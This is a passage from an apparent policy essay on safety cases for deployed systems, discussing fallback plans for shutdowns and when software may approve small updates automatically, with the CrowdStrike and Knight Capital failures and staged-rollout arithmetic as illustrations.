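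Stopping a system can be riskier than leaving it running. Hospital staff who rely on intensive-care software could miss more emergencies if it were suddenly shut off. For such systems, the safety case should specify a fallback in advance, such as extra staff or an earlier version that still passes current tests. Operators will be reluctant to stop a system if they have to invent a fallback during an incident.

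### Approving small changes automatically

If people cannot review every change, software could approve the small ones. This would work like a predetermined change plan in which an update that passes its tests goes into service without anyone reading it.

The main argument for automating approval is that human attention is limited. People who have to approve an update every day will soon approve most of them without much thought. Barrett and colleagues list time pressure, alert fatigue and excessive trust in automation among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight. Software applies the same tests to every update and leaves reviewers more time for changes that need judgement. Automated approval also delivers safety fixes sooner.

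The main objection is that a small change can have a large effect. Barrett and colleagues give two examples while arguing a different point, that ordinary controls can fail to prevent severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. A rule based on the size of a change might have let both through.

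Automated approval is safest when the developer can limit the harm from a mistake. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day and a faulty update causes one extra serious incident every 100,000 miles. Engineers notice the first incident and take a day to withdraw the update. If every car has the update, about ten more incidents will happen during that day. If only one car in a hundred has it, the chance of another incident is about 10 percent. But the first incident would then take about ten days to appear instead of a few hours, so the trial has to last long enough to reveal the fault.

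This protection fails if one incident would be a catastrophe, or if the harm appears long after the update. It also fails if the developer cannot undo the change, as when it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A person should have to approve those changes, however small they look.

People also have to decide which changes software may approve, and that decision can become outdated like any other part of the safety argument. A class of updates that was harmless when a chatbot could only answer questions may be dangerous once the chatbot can spend money. Permission for software to approve changes should therefore expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the system gains new tools or uses. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the updates software has approved, because the software will not flag the ones it approved by mistake.
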